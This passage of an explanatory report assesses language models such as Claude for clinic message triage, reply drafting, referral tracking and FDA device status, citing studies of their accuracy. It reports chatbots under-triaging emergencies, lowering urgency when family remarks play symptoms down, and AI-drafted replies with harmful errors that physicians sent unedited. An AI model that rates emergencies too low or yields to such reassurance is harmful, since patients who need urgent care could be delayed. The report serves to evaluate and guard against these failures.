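Measured results are much worse than the 90% in this example. Basu and colleagues took their 2,000 messages from Medicaid patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio, excluding purely administrative messages. Three physicians judged each message without seeing any tool's answer. The language models received the text of one message, with instructions to put safety first and escalate when in doubt.

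| Tool | Messages flagged | Hazards caught | Hazards missed (of 165) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 30% | 116 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 32% | 112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 2% | 162 |
| Word-frequency model set to catch more | 73% | 85% | 24 |
| Any two of 13 tools agree | 88% | 94% | 10 |

At Claude's rates, the clinic with 20 urgent messages would catch 6 of them, miss 14 and get 126 false alarms.

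Basu and colleagues are generous in presenting the last two rows as workable if clinicians read every flagged message. A clinic that read a random 73% of its messages would catch about 73% of the hazards, and the word-frequency model, which flags that many, catches only 12 percentage points more. In the last row, 10 of the 244 unflagged messages were hazardous, about half the rate in the whole sample, so a clinic that already has to read 88% of its messages might as well read the rest.

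These results have limits. The tools had no access to patients' records, so they would have missed a danger like the one in message 4, and they couldn't ask questions. The patients went to emergency departments about four times as often as the average adult on Medicaid, so another clinic's messages may be different. Anthropic has also released models since Opus 4.7. Still, a clinic should test both a newer model and access to patients' records on its own messages before assuming that either would close a gap this large.

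The study also shows why tests on invented messages can mislead. On 41 scenarios written by physicians, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81.5% of the hazards. It caught all of them when the researchers gave it eight similar examples with the correct answers each time. On the real messages, the same examples lowered its detection rate from 30% to 22%.

In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a small model trained for the task rated urgency correctly 81% of the time. Its test messages were also synthetic, so the same caution applies.

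### Emergencies that health chatbots rated too low

Chatbots that advise patients directly also have to judge urgency, and several 2026 studies measured how often they under-triage, or rate a case as less urgent than it is. The best-known figure is 52%, from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses.

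All 64 responses were about four written cases of two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. One patient, much like the writer of message 3, was wheezing after using a rescue inhaler four times. Given only the symptoms, ChatGPT Health told this patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 15 of 16 runs. It made no such errors in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis. The 52% is good evidence that ChatGPT Health is weak on conditions that get worse over hours, but it isn't an error rate for emergencies in general.

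The way researchers collect the answer also affects the measured rate of under-triage. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same four cases to six other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under-triage was 17% with the original exam-style prompt, 50% when the models answered in their own words, and 21% when they read a natural message but had to answer with a single letter. Every free-text answer scored as under-triage advised same-day care. The scale had no level for that, so the scorers put these answers under "24 to 48 hours".

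This is a reason for a clinic to include a same-day level and have Claude choose from a list. Across all 60 original cases, natural messages with a one-letter answer gave the highest accuracy (84.4%), compared with 78.7% for free text.

Results for other conditions and newer models vary:

- Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.6, 112 written psychiatric cases. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. But 97% of all their errors were in the other direction, and they rated only about 20% of the cases that needed care within a week correctly.
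- In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, under-triage of high-risk cases was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.
- Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, the newest Claude model in any of these studies. It sent 93% of emergencies to the emergency department, while GPT-5.6 Sol sent all of them.

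Cai and colleagues submitted each of their 50 cases three times. Claude gave the same level all three times in 78% of cases, the lowest share of the six models. For 3 of the 25 emergencies, at least one run didn't send the patient to the emergency department. A clinic could run each message two or three times and act on the most urgent answer. This would catch some misses but also cause more false alarms.

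In the psychiatric cases, the chatbots often recognized that someone was rapidly getting worse but mistakenly chose a lower level because the person had no active plan for suicide. The instructions should tell Claude that the absence of one danger sign doesn't cancel another.

Reassurance from family or friends can also lower a rating. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks that played down the symptoms, the share of ratings that changed in borderline cases rose from 3% to 13%. Claude may have the same weakness. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave 16 versions of the asthma case to Claude Opus, it recommended emergency care in only 7, and its recommendations varied most when the message included this kind of reassurance. A remark such as "My husband thinks I'm overreacting" should not affect the level.

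### Differences by language and patient group

The tools did worse on the Medicaid patients' messages than on the physicians' scenarios. The patients wrote at about a fifth-grade level and used informal expressions in 59% of messages, compared with 20% of the scenarios. Basu and colleagues suspect that this difference in language contributed to the errors, although the messages and scenarios also contained different kinds of hazard. If they're right, a tool tested on tidy messages will be least reliable for patients with less education, who may also find it harder to get an appointment.

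Evidence on whether under-triage varies by race is inconclusive. Ramaswamy and colleagues found under-triage in 17.0% of responses about Black patients and 14.3% of those about White patients. With so few errors to compare, the true rate for Black patients could be anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than the rate for White patients to 14 points higher.

Cai and colleagues ran their test only in Chinese, so their results can't show whether Claude would have done better in English. None of the urgency studies described here gave a model the same messages in two languages. Basu and colleagues' sample provides little evidence about Spanish speakers, since only 3.7% of the patients were Hispanic, compared with 29% of Medicaid enrollees nationally.

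A clinic can run the missing comparison itself. Bilingual staff write 50 messages in each language, with the same facts and in the words patients use. Half of the messages should be urgent. If Claude rates the Spanish versions as less urgent, those messages should go straight to a nurse who reads Spanish. Staff should do the same with messages from a parent or other relative, who may not know every symptom.

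### Drafting replies

Claude should draft a reply only after a person has confirmed the urgency, and never for an emergency, when the patient needs a phone call. For other messages, the steps are:

1. Claude lists the patient's questions and the facts from the record that bear on them, with dates.
2. If a fact is missing, the draft asks the patient for it.
3. Claude writes a short reply that answers each question and explains when to call back.
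4. The clinician checks every drug, dose, test result and waiting time against the record, then edits and sends the reply.
5. The message stays open if the reply asks a question or promises a further step.

The second step addresses a known weakness of language models, their trouble asking patients for more information. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto et al., 2026) compared drafts from six models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with replies that clinicians wrote, and found that models had particular difficulty with this. For example, a model tends to go straight to advice about back pain when a clinician might first ask where it hurts.

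The drafts also contained a lot that clinicians would delete. With minimal instructions, drafts from three small models covered about a quarter of the content in the clinicians' ideal replies, but only 7% of the drafted text matched anything in those replies. Adding a description of eight elements of a good reply to the prompt raised the coverage slightly and left the excess about the same. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the draft was 103 words long and the physician's own reply was 59.

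NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians started from the AI draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. Those replies took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds for replies written from scratch. Saving 24 seconds on each of 19 replies comes to just under eight minutes per 100 drafts. Spending six seconds looking at each of the 81 unused drafts would cancel that saving.

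Other studies have found similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and finds that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts, edited nearly all the ones they used, and saved time only in some studies. Many still felt their workload was lighter. That may be a real benefit, since starting from a blank page is tiring, but it doesn't justify scheduling more patients.

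The quality of draft replies depends partly on how a hospital sets up the model. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages. They preferred drafts from two systems the hospital managed itself to those from Epic's built-in tool, mainly because they were more complete and empathetic. The clinicians also expected to edit these drafts less, but the researchers didn't measure editing time.

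### Flawed drafts that clinicians sent

All of these arrangements rely on the clinician to catch mistakes. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues tested this with 20 primary care physicians. Each physician handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained an error. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. Only one physician corrected all four, and each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20.

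Physicians sent 35–45% of flawed AI drafts of patient messages without any edits, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The errors included false statements and omissions that could have harmed a patient, yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

A simulation with 20 people can't establish how often this happens in practice. Physicians may be more careful with their own patients, whose histories they know, or less careful at the end of a long day. But the result fits what happens when payers' reviewers accept a recommendation without opening the record. It means that having a clinician review every draft is a weak safeguard unless someone measures the reviews.

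A clinic can run the same test on its own staff with practice messages before it turns the tool on. It can also make errors easier to see by listing facts about the patient above each draft. If the draft for message 4 read "Yes, ibuprofen is fine for a headache", a busy clinician might well send it, but would be more likely to notice the error if the list included "takes warfarin". The studies described here didn't test this layout, so the clinic should compare drafts with and without the list in its trial.

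### Tracking referrals and handoffs

A patient who gets no reply to a message may write again. But when a referral goes missing, the doctor may assume that the specialist saw the patient, while the specialist's office has never heard of them. Staff can only catch this by checking for expected visits that haven't happened.

Suppose the doctor of the patient with back pain sends a referral to a spine surgeon. Each stage needs proof that it happened and a date on which someone will ask if it hasn't. The time limits here are examples for a non-urgent referral:

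| Stage | Proof | Staff follow up after |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's office has the referral | Confirmation from the office | 2 working days |
| Patient has an appointment | Date in the record | 7 days |
| Patient attended | Visit note or a call to the office | 1 day after the appointment |
| Report came back | Surgeon's letter in the chart | 14 days after the appointment |
| Doctor acted on it | Signed plan, and the patient knows about it | 3 working days after the letter |

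A referral stays open until it reaches the last stage or someone records why it is no longer needed. A booked appointment doesn't close it, because patients miss appointments, and an unread letter doesn't close it either.

Tracking referrals and follow-up tests mostly requires a list with dates, which a record system or spreadsheet can handle without a language model. Claude is useful when the information needed to update the list is in free text. It can match a faxed letter to an open referral, or find "repeat the MRI in three months" in the letter and propose a new item for the list. A staff member should confirm each match, because attaching a letter to the wrong patient would close that patient's referral and leave the correct one open.

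When one clinician or team hands a patient to another, the sender should list the unfinished tasks, the pending test results and the person who will act on each. The sender remains responsible until a named receiver accepts the handoff. Claude can draft the list from the record, but staff should check it for omissions against the record system's own list of pending tests and orders.

The final check is to count the referrals. If a clinic sent 200 in May, it might find that doctors have acted on 140, that 12 have a recorded reason for cancellation, and that 48 are still open with a name and a date. These add up to 200. If they added up to 197, the clinic would have to find the three missing patients from the original orders. The total has to come from the record system, not Claude, because Claude can't count a referral it overlooked.

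Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for either task. *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?* (Paris, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models rated the urgency of 100 hypothetical referrals for problems around the eye. Such a test can show whether a model ranks referrals correctly, but not whether fewer patients get lost in the referral process, which a clinic also needs to know.

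Deans similarly argues that, for AI tools that prompt patients to seek care, the number of referrals shows little about whether patients reached the right service or how long it took. A clinic that tries Claude for this work should compare the share of referrals that reach the last stage, and the time they take, with the same figures from before. It should introduce the list of dates before Claude, or it won't know which helped.

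### When the tool is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some health software as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law, software for purely administrative work isn't a device. Neither is software that supports clinical decisions, if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines.
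- It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to the patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

How a clinic uses Claude's output therefore matters as much as what the output is:

| Use | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Sending billing questions to the billing office | Not a device |
| Tracking whether a referral has an appointment | Not a device |
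| Drafting clinical advice that a clinician checks against the record | Probably not a device |
| Rating urgency for a nurse, with the deciding words quoted | Uncertain, especially for emergencies |
| Telling patients directly how soon they need care | Probably a device |

The fourth row is uncertain because the decisions may be time-critical. In its 2022 guidance on decision support, the FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, partly because the user may have no time to check the reasoning. The agency revised that guidance in January 2026, so a clinic needs advice based on the current version. Basu and colleagues describe the guidance as covering software that recommends specific actions for patients or is part of the clinical workflow. On that broad reading, a tool that rates urgency would need FDA oversight.

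Staffing could also affect whether the tool counts as a device. Medical assistants or care coordinators are often the first to read messages, and a clinic can't assume that the FDA would count them as health professionals who can judge the basis of a rating. The same problem arises if low-rated messages go unread, since nobody reviews the software's reasons for those ratings. Having a nurse confirm the ratings and a person read every message makes the tool safer and strengthens the case that it isn't a device.
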